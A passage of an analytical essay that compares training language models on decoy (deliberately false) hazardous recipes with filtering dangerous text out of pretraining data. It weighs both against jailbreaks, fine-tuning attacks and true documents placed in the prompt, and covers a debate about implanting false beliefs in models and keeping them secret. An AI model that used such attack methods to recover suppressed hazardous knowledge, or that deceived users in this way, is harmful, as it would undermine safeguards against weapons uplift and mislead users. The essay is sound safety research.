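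A model with search might therefore use a good reference work to correct a decoy, or it might repeat a false version that appears on many pages. The models in these experiments read the texts side by side, so the results do not show how often a search result overrides something a model learned in training.

### Facts that reasoning cannot settle

Better reasoning helps a model spot a decoy only when the model knows something relevant to reason from. A model that understands baking could work out that frozen butter will not mix properly and that a hot cake should not go straight into the freezer, but not whether a particular cake needs 30 minutes or 35. That depends on the tin, the batter and the oven, and somebody found it out by baking. Deeb and Roger relied on the same distinction when they chose facts for their tests. General knowledge is enough to rule out the World Health Organization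 being a million years old, but not to decide whether it was founded in 1948 or 1949.

A decoy could still mislead a model that spots all but one of its errors, if that error is in a critical detail that the model cannot work out and does not have stored in its parameters.

Some invented numbers show how much protection this might give. Suppose general knowledge tells a model only that the right oven temperature lies between 300°F and 450°F, and the cake succeeds anywhere from 340°F to 360°F. A random guess within the plausible range then works with probability 20/150, or about 13%. More generally, if the plausible range has width R and the range that works has width w, the chance for n independent details of this kind is

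(w/R)ⁿ

With two such details, the chance falls to about 2%. A model that knows more science can narrow the range R. If it can narrow each range to 60 degrees, the chance is 33% for one detail and 11% for two.

A decoy's false value has to lie outside the range that works, or the recipe will succeed anyway, but inside the range that seems plausible, or the model may reject it. Fewer values meet both conditions as models learn more about why a procedure works. A detail usually matters for some physical reason, and a model that understands the reason can often estimate the right value. The most durable decoys would therefore change details with narrow tolerances that people normally discover by trial and error and rarely publish.

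Other people can use trial and error too. If one temperature is unknown, someone could cover the range from 300°F to 450°F by baking eight cakes at 20-degree intervals. With two unknown details of the same kind, it could take 64 cakes if a failed cake gives no clue about which detail was wrong. This is only tedious for a cake, but it could be a serious obstacle where each attempt is expensive, slow or likely to attract attention, even for someone with a model that can detect that the recipe is wrong.

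## Decoys compared with filtering: protection, side effects and honesty

Filtering, the main alternative to decoys, is meant to keep a model from ever learning a true recipe by removing the relevant text before training starts. A model that has never learned the recipe cannot pick it out from a decoy, recite it after a jailbreak or recover it with a little retraining. Researchers have tested filtering more thoroughly than decoys.

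### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues had to search about 410 million web documents. Most had nothing to do with biology, and running a classifier on every one would have wasted compute, so they began with a list of keywords.

To make the list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the kind of biology they wanted to remove. They then used the model to check each term for relevance to biological risk, and dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. About 92% of the web documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, so they went straight into the training data.

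The researchers could then run the classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, on the rest. Suppose a developer wanted to remove cake recipes. A page about washing a car in winter might contain "sponge" and "icing" and fail the keyword test. The classifier uses the meaning of the whole passage, so it should let that page through. It gave each document a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed anything above about 0.01 because they would rather lose harmless text than miss dangerous text.

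They tested two main filters. The strict filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the keyword test, about 35 million documents, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The looser filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier during annealing. Building and running the classifier version took 0.6% to 0.8% as much computation as training the model.

| Test | No filter | Looser filter | Strict filter | Random guessing |
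|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, completion version | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% | Varies |

Many of the multiple-choice questions are easy to guess, which helps explain why scores fell only from 52.8% to about 40%. On the completion version, which is harder to guess, the filtered models did little or no better than chance. Their general scores changed by less than two percentage points, up in one case and down in the other.

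The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps, more than any earlier study they found had reported. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for over ten times as long as models with protections added after pretraining. The attack was still small in absolute terms, since each run took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more.

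Filtering removes text from a model's training data but leaves it on the web. Axios reports that when developers leave virology data out of a biological model, outsiders can fine-tune the model on whatever is still online. Over 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would restrict access to a small set of the riskiest biological data and leave most biological data open. If the framework worked, it would make fine-tuning attacks harder on both filtered models and models trained with decoys.

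### Filtering parts of a document

If a long memoir contains one cake recipe, a filter that works on whole documents has to discard the memoir or keep the recipe. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

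They first labelled a sample of text by checking which internal features of an existing language model responded to each token. They then trained a smaller classifier on those labels and ran it over the training data. The classifier used the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version, the new model could see medical tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

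Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. When medical tokens were hidden from their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match it with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly but had no effect on other subjects.

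These models are small by current standards, and the method is sensitive to mistakes. The classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. Even a small increase in errors, added at random, made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can compensate, but the model also loses more harmless knowledge. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through.

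Anthropic's filter for weapons information had a smaller measured effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while useful capabilities held up. A third-party summary gives the scores as 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. If guessing scores 25%, accuracy above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

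By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed 46% of the lead on the full WMDP-Bio test and all of it on the completion version. These figures can't be used to rank the filters because the tests and models were different, but they show that a "filtered" model may have learned almost nothing about a subject or most of what it would have learned without the filter.

### The same tests for both methods

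| Test | Filtering | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Little knowledge for a jailbreak to release | Mostly false answers on the topics covered, in Wang and colleagues' experiment |
| Fine-tuning attacks | Resisted 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment | Flawed answers fell from 83% to 30% in one of Russinovich's models |
| True documents in the prompt | The model can use them | Apparently untested on dangerous procedures |
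| Cost | Under 1% extra computation, but only while training a new model | Cheap to generate, expensive to check; can be added to a finished model |
| Text the filter misses | The model may learn it | Decoys may compete with it |
| Legitimate science | Gaps in knowledge | False answers, to an extent that is mostly unmeasured |

Most of these results come from separate studies with different models, so the table doesn't show which method protects better. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment on small chat models comes closest to a direct comparison, and both methods did badly in it. Training on wrong answers largely failed, as described earlier. Removing toxic and harmful text from the training data made a model only slightly harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes, and it made the model more vulnerable to prompts filled with examples.

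O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to help with a harmful request. A model can pick up such tendencies from almost anywhere. If so, filtering should suit the same targets as decoy recipes, because decoys also depend on precise details.

The models that Wang and colleagues trained on false hazardous text became easier to jailbreak with an automated attack, whereas no one appears to have found that filtering out dangerous biology has this effect. But when the attacker included 16 answered questions in the prompt, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing, protected multiple-choice answers better than filtering did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

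The evidence on fine-tuning is less consistent than the 10,000-step result suggests. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. Compared with a model treated with a leading unlearning method, a model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much text, while a model with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, a different subject and larger models, any of which could explain why document filtering looked so much stronger in their study.

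Filtering fails when the true information is in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, as expected, because filtering removes training on a subject but not the ability to use text about it. Circuit breaking prevented this, but once the researchers also fine-tuned the model, no defence they tested worked.

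How much this matters depends on what the attacker still needs. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can give a model the right documents could also read them without it, which limits how much the model helps. But the model could still explain a difficult document or combine several. Decoys might interfere with that if the model relied on the false claims from its training over the document it was given, but it might equally copy the correct value from the document.

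Decoys have their clearest advantage in cost, because a developer can add them to a finished model by fine-tuning it. Filtering requires pretraining a new model, and the filter's 0.8% is small only because pretraining costs so much. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability just before release could therefore spend a few days adding decoys instead of starting again. However, the work of checking decoys grows with the number of procedures.

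### Whether decoys can cover what a filter misses

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of the dangerous documents in its labelled test set. Nobody knows the figure for the actual training data, which hasn't been labelled. Most of the labelled examples were scientific papers, though the researchers had a language model rewrite some as lectures, articles and exams. The classifier was trained only on English text, so it could be less reliable on other languages.

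Dilution takes far fewer decoys after a filter has removed most of the true pages. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 pages with the true cake recipe. Cutting the true share to 1% by dilution alone takes 990,000 decoys. If a filter first removes 98% of the true pages, 200 remain, and 19,800 decoys are enough. This is the best argument for combining the methods, because the filter reduces the number of decoys needed, and the decoys dilute the pages the filter missed without anyone having to find them.

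The experiment with false biology papers did not support this, but it was a poor test because the filtered models had so little knowledge left to suppress. A filter like the one Chen and colleagues tested, which preserved most of the model's advantage over random guessing, would leave more for decoys to suppress. It would also better match the situation of a developer who cannot remove 8% of its training data.

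Combining decoys with filtering could be worse than filtering alone, because decoys bring the subject back into the training data. A realistic decoy has to use the right vocabulary and get most of the background right, which may be part of why the false papers often raised test scores. If the filtered subject were cake baking, decoy recipes would teach the model what an oven is for, what goes into the batter and the order of the steps. An attacker would then only have to correct a few details instead of teaching the model the whole subject.

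Decoys could also undermine a less obvious benefit of filtering. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens hidden were easier to teach to refuse medical questions. They suggest that the models were learning to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is easy. Realistic decoys would make the dangerous subject familiar again. Researchers could test this by adding decoys to a filtered model's training data and repeating the refusal experiment.

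Decoys therefore seem most useful when filtering has partly failed, and least useful when it has succeeded. A developer would need to know which had happened before adding decoys, and multiple-choice scores are a weak guide to that.

### Missing science and false science

Both methods can harm people who use a model for legitimate biology, chemistry or medicine. Filtering's side effects are fairly easy to see because researchers can look at what they removed. O'Brien and colleagues published random samples of documents that the looser filter took out of the annealing mixture. These documents included papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, and an encyclopedia article about combining antibiotics. Some had nothing to do with biology. The filter discarded a news report on oil prices because it mentioned Covid-19, and an article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

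Academic papers made up most of the losses. The general test scores held up, but those tests measure common sense, reading and knowledge of many school and university subjects, so they could miss a decline in the quality of advice on treating hepatitis, for example. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests do not detect. They expect better classifiers to reduce the losses. One of their weaker filters removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

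Better classifiers cannot determine which data should count as dangerous. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which biological data poses meaningful risks, so some developers are guessing. Developers making decoys have to make the same decision, and their mistakes are more serious. If they wrongly class a vaccine protocol as dangerous, the model learns a false version of the protocol, whereas with filtering it would only lack the real one.

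Missing knowledge can be harmful. A model that has learned nothing about how attackers break into software may write insecure code, and its user may not notice. But missing knowledge tends to produce poor answers across the whole subject, which gives the user a chance to notice the problem. A decoy is correct in most respects and wrong in one that matters, so an honest researcher may trust it until an experiment fails.

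The extent of this problem is mostly unknown. Wang and colleagues' college chemistry test may have been too broad to detect it, and they did not ask working scientists to use the altered models. A useful test would take the legitimate procedures that share the most steps with a dangerous one and compare the model's error rate on them before and after training on the decoys.

Filtering also makes it easier to serve trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could give approved researchers access to a database of the missing documents. The model's ability to use information in the prompt is an advantage here, though it is a weakness in an open-weight model. Rathi and Radford propose releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to approved users. They found that most of filtering's effect arises early in training, and infer that a developer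 could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently. With decoys, the developer would have to give trusted users a separate model, or hope that correct documents override the false claims.

### A gap or a falsehood

An ideal filtered model, asked for the recipe, would reply that it does not know, which would be true and mislead no one. A model trained on decoys gives a false recipe as though it were correct. The developer is deceiving the model and, through it, the user. If the training has worked, the model itself is not lying in the ordinary sense, because it has no better information.

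Filtered models do not reliably answer "I don't know". Some of Rathi and Radford's models answered medical questions with nonsense, such as repeating the word "bacteria". Others gave fluent but false answers, such as that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. For the reader, a false answer like this may differ little from one caused by a decoy, although nobody planned the error.

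A developer can correct this with further training. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse consumer health questions while still answering everyday questions. The model with hidden medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, without noticeably more refusals elsewhere. The model with whole documents removed did much worse, refusing everyday questions almost as often as medical ones. A similar method could presumably teach a model to say that its training did not cover the subject instead of refusing.

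A developer cannot do quite the same for a decoy. It could teach the model to warn users that some of its information on a subject is deliberately false, which would be honest, but the model would still state particular falsehoods unless it declined to answer. If it always declined, the decoys would reach only people who bypassed the refusal. Russinovich's scheme works this way, and it deceives far fewer people than a decoy that anyone might receive.

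### Kulveit's case against deceiving models

Jan Kulveit thought that implanting false beliefs in language models was a bad idea even when the purpose was safety. Apart from his doubts about whether the beliefs would last, his exchange with Sam Marks contains roughly this argument:

1. A model can learn that its developer plants false claims in its training. (Empirical.)
2. This sets up an adversarial relationship and makes the model more paranoid and distressed. (Empirical.)
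3. Developers will sometimes need models to believe them. (Empirical.)
4. Fine-tuning is a channel that a model has special reason to trust, so planting lies there is worse than failing to remove lies from web pages. (Moral.)
5. Telling the model about the practice does not repair the damage. (Empirical.)

The conclusion is that developers should not use the technique, at least in models that many people rely on. Marks defended the research but accepted more of this than one might expect.

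**Finding out.** The first premise is hard to deny now that Anthropic has published the method, since later models may be trained on descriptions of it. Marks acknowledged that publishing might have been a mistake. But earlier research with important results had already relied on the method, and he thought keeping those results secret would have been worse.

Marks agreed that the technique could create an adversarial relationship and make models more paranoid, but only if developers used it in widely deployed models. He saw less of a problem in research. Kulveit doubted that research and deployment could be kept apart, because researchers often want an experiment to resemble real use as closely as possible. Results are less reliable if a model can tell that it is in an experiment, but a model that can't tell may carry its distrust over to real use. He added that Claude had sometimes suspected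 Anthropic of lying to it in experiments before the company published this method.

Marks gave two reasons for keeping the distinction. A deployed model runs in far more copies, so if deception violates a model's preferences, deceiving a deployed model does so on a larger scale. Developers may also need a trusted way to communicate with models acting in the real world, for example so that models offered a deal believe the developer will honour it. He was fairly uncertain about this second reason, because researchers already tell models many false things in tests, and deployed models might suspect that they too are being tested.

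**Trust in training.** Kulveit thought there were moral reasons not to lie, whatever the listener prefers, and practical reasons to remain a trustworthy partner. He said that respecting models' preferences was not his main concern. Pretraining data already contains lies, spam and propaganda that nobody can remove completely, but developers select fine-tuning data to guide the model. This makes fine-tuning data, along with the system prompt, the closest thing to direct instruction. Kulveit thought planting falsehoods in fine-tuning data broke an implicit contract.

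Marks asked in response whether Kulveit would object as strongly to putting the same documents into pretraining, or to editing a model's parameters directly so that it recalled a false fact. The first question matters for decoys because a developer can choose the stage of training at which to add them. Kulveit's comparison suggests that adding them in pretraining would be less objectionable, since a model has less reason to trust web text. But he excused the lies in pretraining partly because they are unavoidable, and a developer can easily avoid lies that it writes itself. His argument could therefore apply to decoys at any stage, though less strongly at earlier ones.

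Marks thought that disclosing the decoys through a general warning, like the virology professor's in his analogy, would remove most of the hazard. Kulveit thought disclosure could make matters worse, because the model would learn that even its most privileged source is unreliable.

The professor's warning works because students know which course it applies to and can check the professor's honesty on other subjects. A model would have to trust its developer's assurance that the deception is limited to virology, even though the developer has just admitted to deceiving it. The developer could make that assurance more credible by letting outsiders inspect the training data, but the model would then have to trust the outsiders.

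Marks's evidence that models kept repeating implanted claims after a warning concerns whether the decoys survive, not whether the model still trusts its developer, so it does not settle this disagreement. Researchers could test trust by training two copies of a model on the same decoys and warning only one of them. They could then give both copies true but surprising statements from the developer on unrelated subjects and see which copy believes them. No one appears to have published such a test.

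Anthropic follows Marks's view and advises developers to be cautious about using the technique outside research and to tell the model about it. A developer that filters its data does not need to make this choice, because it can tell the model exactly what it left out without giving the model a new reason to doubt what remains.

### What disclosure costs

Anything a developer tells a widely used model is likely to reach users. The model may mention the decoys when someone asks about its training, or someone may extract the warning with a jailbreak. The developer could train the model to keep the secret, but that would add a second deception. A developer who follows Anthropic's advice should therefore assume that attackers know the decoys exist.

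The loss of secrecy need not destroy the protection. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of baking the cake without the model and a 2% chance if they follow the decoy. While the decoys are secret, everyone who relies on the model has a 2% chance. If half of them hear about the decoys and go back to other sources, the average chance is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

More generally, if a fraction *a* of users stop relying on the model, the overall chance of success is (1 − *a*)p_d + *a*p₀, where p_d is the chance with the decoy and p₀ the chance without the model. This is never higher than p₀ as long as the decoy is no better than having no model. Disclosure therefore means that decoys mislead fewer of the people who could have found the answer elsewhere, but it does not create hazardous uplift. It may also persuade some people not to try.

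The calculation assumes that users either follow the model or ignore it, but a careful user might check its answer instead. If a decoy gets four of five settings right, someone who knows to be suspicious can look up each setting separately, which may be easier than finding a complete recipe. The decoy then gives real help, and the user knows to check it because of the warning. Disclosure would do less to undermine decoys with several errors, but those would also be easier to recognise.

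Filtering loses much less than decoys do when people learn about it. An attacker who knows that a model never read about a subject knows what to add, but still has to obtain it. Even so, developers say little about their filters. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had filtered the pretraining data of an open-weight model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. O'Brien and colleagues could not find a developer that had explained precisely what it removed and how well the removal worked.

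Similar secrecy about decoys would be more harmful. A virologist who does not know about them may base an experiment on a false answer and face the physical risks of running it, whereas an undisclosed gap left by filtering may waste their time on a vague answer. Secrecy could also mislead outside evaluators, who might see a model repeatedly give the wrong recipe, conclude that it had never learned the right one, and judge it safe to release as an open-weight model.

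A developer could reasonably publish which subjects contain decoys and keep the false details private. Honest users would then know where to check the model's answers. The list of false details would need strong protection, because an attacker who obtained it would know which details to distrust. A lightly altered decoy with its errors marked is close to a true recipe. Filtering carries a similar risk, since the discarded documents are a ready-made collection of dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the documents they removed.

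## Dangers to people who follow a decoy

Someone who believes a decoy recipe may try it, and could then be handling heat, toxic materials or live microbes with faulty instructions. A decoy that wastes months of a would-be attacker's time is much easier to defend than one that puts a neighbour or a curious fifteen-year-old in hospital.

### Believable, useless and safe to try

A decoy should convince the person who reads it, fail when they try it, and hurt nobody. Making it fail is easier than making it safe, because a convincing decoy usually stays close to the real procedure, including the dangerous parts.

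Wang and colleagues printed a sample decoy for an incendiary weapon. It used ordinary kitchen supplies, so it seems fairly harmless but also easy to recognize as fake. They report no test of whether it was safe to try, and kitchen supplies can still burn or cut someone.

To fool a reader with some knowledge, a decoy has to name the right sort of equipment and put most of the steps in a sensible order, so anyone who follows it carries out much of the real procedure. Plausible claims also hold up better in the model, as *Believe It or Not* found.

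The cake recipe shows how little room this can leave. Suppose, as before, that any oven temperature from 300°F to 450°F sounds plausible and that the cake succeeds from 340°F to 360°F. Suppose also that a cake baked below 320°F makes people ill and one baked above 400°F catches fire. The false temperature then has to lie between 320°F and 340°F or between 360°F and 400°F, which is 60 degrees out of the plausible 150. If P is the set of plausible values, W the values that work and S the values that are safe to try, the developer needs a value in

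(P ∩ S) \ W

Some details of a real weapon may have no safe decoy value, because every value a knowledgeable reader would believe either works or hurts someone.

The danger also depends on when the error takes effect. A baker who starts with frozen butter gets stuck at the mixing bowl and may never light the oven. If the only mistake is to put the hot cake straight into the freezer, the baker has already run all the risks of baking a good cake. Early failure is therefore safer, but it wastes little of an attacker's time and money and makes the faulty step easy to find. Late failure wastes more of both and leaves more steps to check. So the decoys that would most frustrate a persistent attacker are often the most dangerous to follow.

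### Why harmlessness is hard to certify

An expert could read a decoy and rule out the obvious dangers, but novices do not follow recipes exactly. If a baker might either follow each of the five settings in the cake recipe or replace it with one of two alternatives, the expert has 3⁵, or 243, versions to check. People also make larger batches, skip steps and work in badly ventilated rooms.

Trying the decoy out gives better evidence, but it takes many trials to show that a risk is small. Suppose testers try it n times and nobody gets hurt. If the chance of injury per attempt is h, a clean record like this has probability (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

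h ≈ 3/n

Sixty safe trials of a decoy rule out only a risk of injury above about 5% per trial, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 safe trials. Careful experts would run these trials, and they are not the people most likely to get hurt.

The testing is itself sensitive. Testers need the true recipe to judge how far the decoy departs from it, and their notes would record which changes make the procedure fail and which leave it working. Those notes could reveal the true recipe even if nobody wrote it down. For some weapons, the materials or the attempt itself may also be illegal.

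*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site trial mentioned earlier, in which novices did safe stand-ins for the work of making a virus. The trial still needed a laboratory with safety controls, approval from an ethics board, and safety training for everyone. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing, and authorised publication. An ethics board would probably not let researchers give novices deliberately false instructions for something hazardous, so developers may never have direct evidence about the people they are most worried about hurting.

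Language models are a poor substitute for such tests. The judge in Russinovich's experiments assessed whether a flaw would stop a procedure from working, not whether it would injure the person following it.

### Who might follow or rely on one

Of the people a decoy can injure, attackers have the weakest claim to protection. Many people who ask a model about weapons may never have harmed anyone, and a decoy can injure some who would have lost interest before they hurt anyone.

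If an attempt to follow a decoy recipe goes wrong in a block of flats, the fire or fumes endanger neighbours who had no part in it, as well as the firefighters and police who respond. The attacker's children or flatmates may be even closer to the danger.

A curious teenager is perhaps the person a decoy could most easily hurt. Someone who wants a loud bang or a good story will probably not compare sources, and is more likely to try a recipe if the materials are already in the house. A refusal might make that person give up, but a decoy gives them something to try. Developers who base decoys on household goods, hoping to keep them harmless, also make them easy for anyone to test.

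Students and researchers may ask about the same materials for ordinary reasons. A false detail could spoil an experiment, or cause an accident if it concerned storage, protective equipment or disposal. Trained people can check an answer with supervisors or reference books, but they may not do so unless they have some reason to doubt it.

A decoy could also mislead clinicians and emergency workers. Suppose a man is ill after following one, and a doctor asks a model what he was exposed to. If the model treats the decoy as true, it may describe the product the recipe was supposed to make instead of what the failed attempt produced. The doctor could then prepare for the wrong poison. Nobody appears to have tested this, but deeply implanted claims do affect a model's answers to related questions.

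Developers could try to falsify only the production details and keep everything about symptoms, treatment and clean-up true. That may weaken the decoys, because a consistent false recipe tends to need false explanations of how its ingredients behave. A poisons specialist may need the true explanations.

How many of these people receive a decoy depends largely on when the model gives it.

| When the model gives the decoy | Who is likely to receive it |
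|---|---|
| Whenever someone asks about the subject | Everyone described above |
| Only after a jailbreak | Attackers, safety testers, and anyone who copies a jailbreak, including teenagers |
| Only after someone removes an open-weight model's refusals | The person who did so, and anyone who uses the altered copy |

None of these limits protects neighbours, whose safety depends on what someone else does with the answer. People can also post a decoy on a forum, where readers may not know that it came from a language model.

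### A recipe app that suggested a toxic gas

Dangerous instructions can reach people who never asked for anything dangerous. In 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE offered an app that used a language model to turn leftovers into recipes. FlowingData's *Supermarket provides AI-driven meal planner and is disappointed by the internet* (2023) quotes a Guardian report that the app first attracted attention for unappealing dishes, and that customers then began entering a wider range of household items. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 594*, the app responded to some non-food items with a recipe that would produce a toxic gas.

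Nobody had asked for a poison, but the people who made these requests were probably testing the app rather than looking for a meal to cook. That makes the case more relevant to decoys, because people will try odd requests on any public model to see what happens. There seem to be no reports that anyone followed the recipe.

Museum of Failure's *AI Meal Planner* reports that the supermarket first blamed the users, then warned customers to use their own judgement, and finally limited the app to a fixed list of foods. A fixed list works well for a recipe app, but a general chatbot has to accept questions about almost anything.

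Some cases involve no mischief. *AI Turns Deadly*, an article on hazardous model output, describes machine-written foraging guides on Amazon that misidentified poisonous mushrooms. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Recipe Generators Pose Health Risks with Dangerous Outputs* (2024), describes recipe generators on popular devices suggesting a similar gas-producing mixture. A language model wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence.

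All of these errors were accidental. They show that plausible but wrong instructions can be dangerous even on harmless subjects, but they don't show how often people act on such instructions.

### How much success there is to prevent

The risk of injury might be worth taking if decoys stopped many attacks. How many they would stop depends partly on how many people would otherwise succeed with a model's help. The trial by Hong and colleagues provides the best available evidence on this for novices in a biology laboratory.

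The researchers randomly gave 77 of the 153 novices access to leading language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

By definition, the hazardous uplift here is −1.4 percentage points. The difference means little with so few successes, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Taken at face value, though, the models gave no help on the main measure, so there was none for a decoy to cancel. A decoy could still have prevented successes by leading people away from correct information online, but at most four among the 77 people. The other 73 failed without a decoy, and they would have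 faced whatever dangers it added.

Other results leave open the possibility that language models helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

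For the core sequence, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Multiplying the internet-only success rate of 6.6% by that upper limit gives a rate of about 15% for novices with AI models. On this more pessimistic estimate, a perfect decoy could prevent about 15 successes per 100 novices.

The trial was too small to establish whether models help. Its designers had predicted success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

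The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Models have improved since then, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, even though they switched off the models' safety classifiers. But the trial was in some ways easier than a real plot, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately. Decoys could prevent more successes with stronger models, unless those models also helped people recognize the decoys.

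The models' accidental errors may already have misled people in some of the ways decoys would. In the cloning task, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the right ones about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. Decoys would probably have had less effect in models that already made such errors than in models that are usually right.

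### What a failed attempt is worth

Failure can waste an attacker's time and money, and a discouraged attacker may abandon the plot. But people can also learn from failure. Participants in the trial could attempt each task as often as they liked, and those with models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. An attacker who loses faith in a model might likewise stop using it but continue with the attack.

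How well a decoy protects depends on how many attempts remain once someone has corrected the error. Suppose someone can make only ten attempts at a procedure, each with a 10% chance of success using the true recipe. Their chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they waste the first three attempts on a decoy before correcting it, the chance falls to 52%. If they waste eight, it falls to 19%. Decoys therefore protect best when attempts are expensive or materials are scarce, and when the error is hard to find.

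Wasted attempts can also injure people. If each attempt with the decoy carries a 5% chance of injury, the chance of at least one injury is 14% over three attempts and 34% over eight. Some of this risk may not be new, since making a real weapon is dangerous too. How much risk the decoy adds depends on what the person would have done otherwise, which could be following the true recipe or doing nothing.

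Rodriguez hoped that some errors would bring plotters to the attention of the authorities. A decoy that sends someone to a supplier who reports suspicious orders could do this without hurting anyone. A fire would also attract attention, but the plan would then rely on an accident to expose the plotter. In his published summary, Rodriguez does not discuss injuries to people who follow the errors.

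A rough calculation suggests which decoys might be worth their risks. Suppose 10,000 people follow a decoy, one in 100 of them intends an attack, 5.2% of those attackers would have succeeded, and the decoy stops them all. It then prevents about five attacks. If it also injures 1% of the 10,000, and those 100 people would otherwise have been unhurt, the decoy breaks even only if each attack would have done as much harm as about 19 of those injuries.

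An engineered epidemic would easily pass that test, but a home-made incendiary weapon, one of the four topics in the Anthropic experiment, might not. Only the 5.2% figure comes from evidence, and it measures laboratory tasks, not attacks. Still, the comparison suggests reserving decoys for weapons that could kill many people and making sure that few people without bad intentions receive them.

### Poisoned alcohol under Prohibition

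During Prohibition (1920–1933), the United States government accepted injuries to people who broke the law as a consequence of enforcing it. Bootleggers stole industrial alcohol and sold it as drink. Ravenna (2025) describes in *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway* how the government had manufacturers add toxic chemicals to the alcohol to make it undrinkable.

Bootleggers responded by hiring chemists to make the alcohol drinkable again, and federal officials then ordered deadlier formulas, according to Snopes' *Did the U.S. Government Purposely Poison 10,000 Americans During Prohibition?* (2017). At Christmas 1926, about 60 people fell seriously ill in New York from tainted drink, and at least 23 died within days. A common estimate for the whole period is 10,000 deaths, but Snopes traced it to an article by the science writer Deborah Blum that gave no source. Snopes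 also found no evidence that the government set out to kill drinkers.

Newspapers reported the policy, including a plan to double the poison content, but people kept drinking and dying. Many of the dead were customers further down the supply chain rather than bootleggers. Ravenna notes that richer drinkers could get medicinal whiskey or drink abroad, while working-class drinkers took what was available. Decoys could similarly spread from someone who defeats a model's safeguards to people who only see the recipe reposted.

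Some early additives were fairly harmless and only made the alcohol taste awful, but bootleggers learned to remove them, and later additives were more toxic. A developer whose harmless decoys become easy to recognise may likewise feel pressure to write more realistic and more dangerous ones.

The comparison has limits. An illegal drink threatens mainly the drinker, whereas a biological weapon could kill thousands of strangers, so preventing an attack could justify more risk. A decoy can also be harmless to the person who follows it, as long as it fails to produce a weapon.

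### The law on spring guns

American courts have considered a similar problem in cases about traps. In the leading case, Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that people had been breaking into for about ten years. In 1967 the Brineys tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door, and the shot destroyed much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

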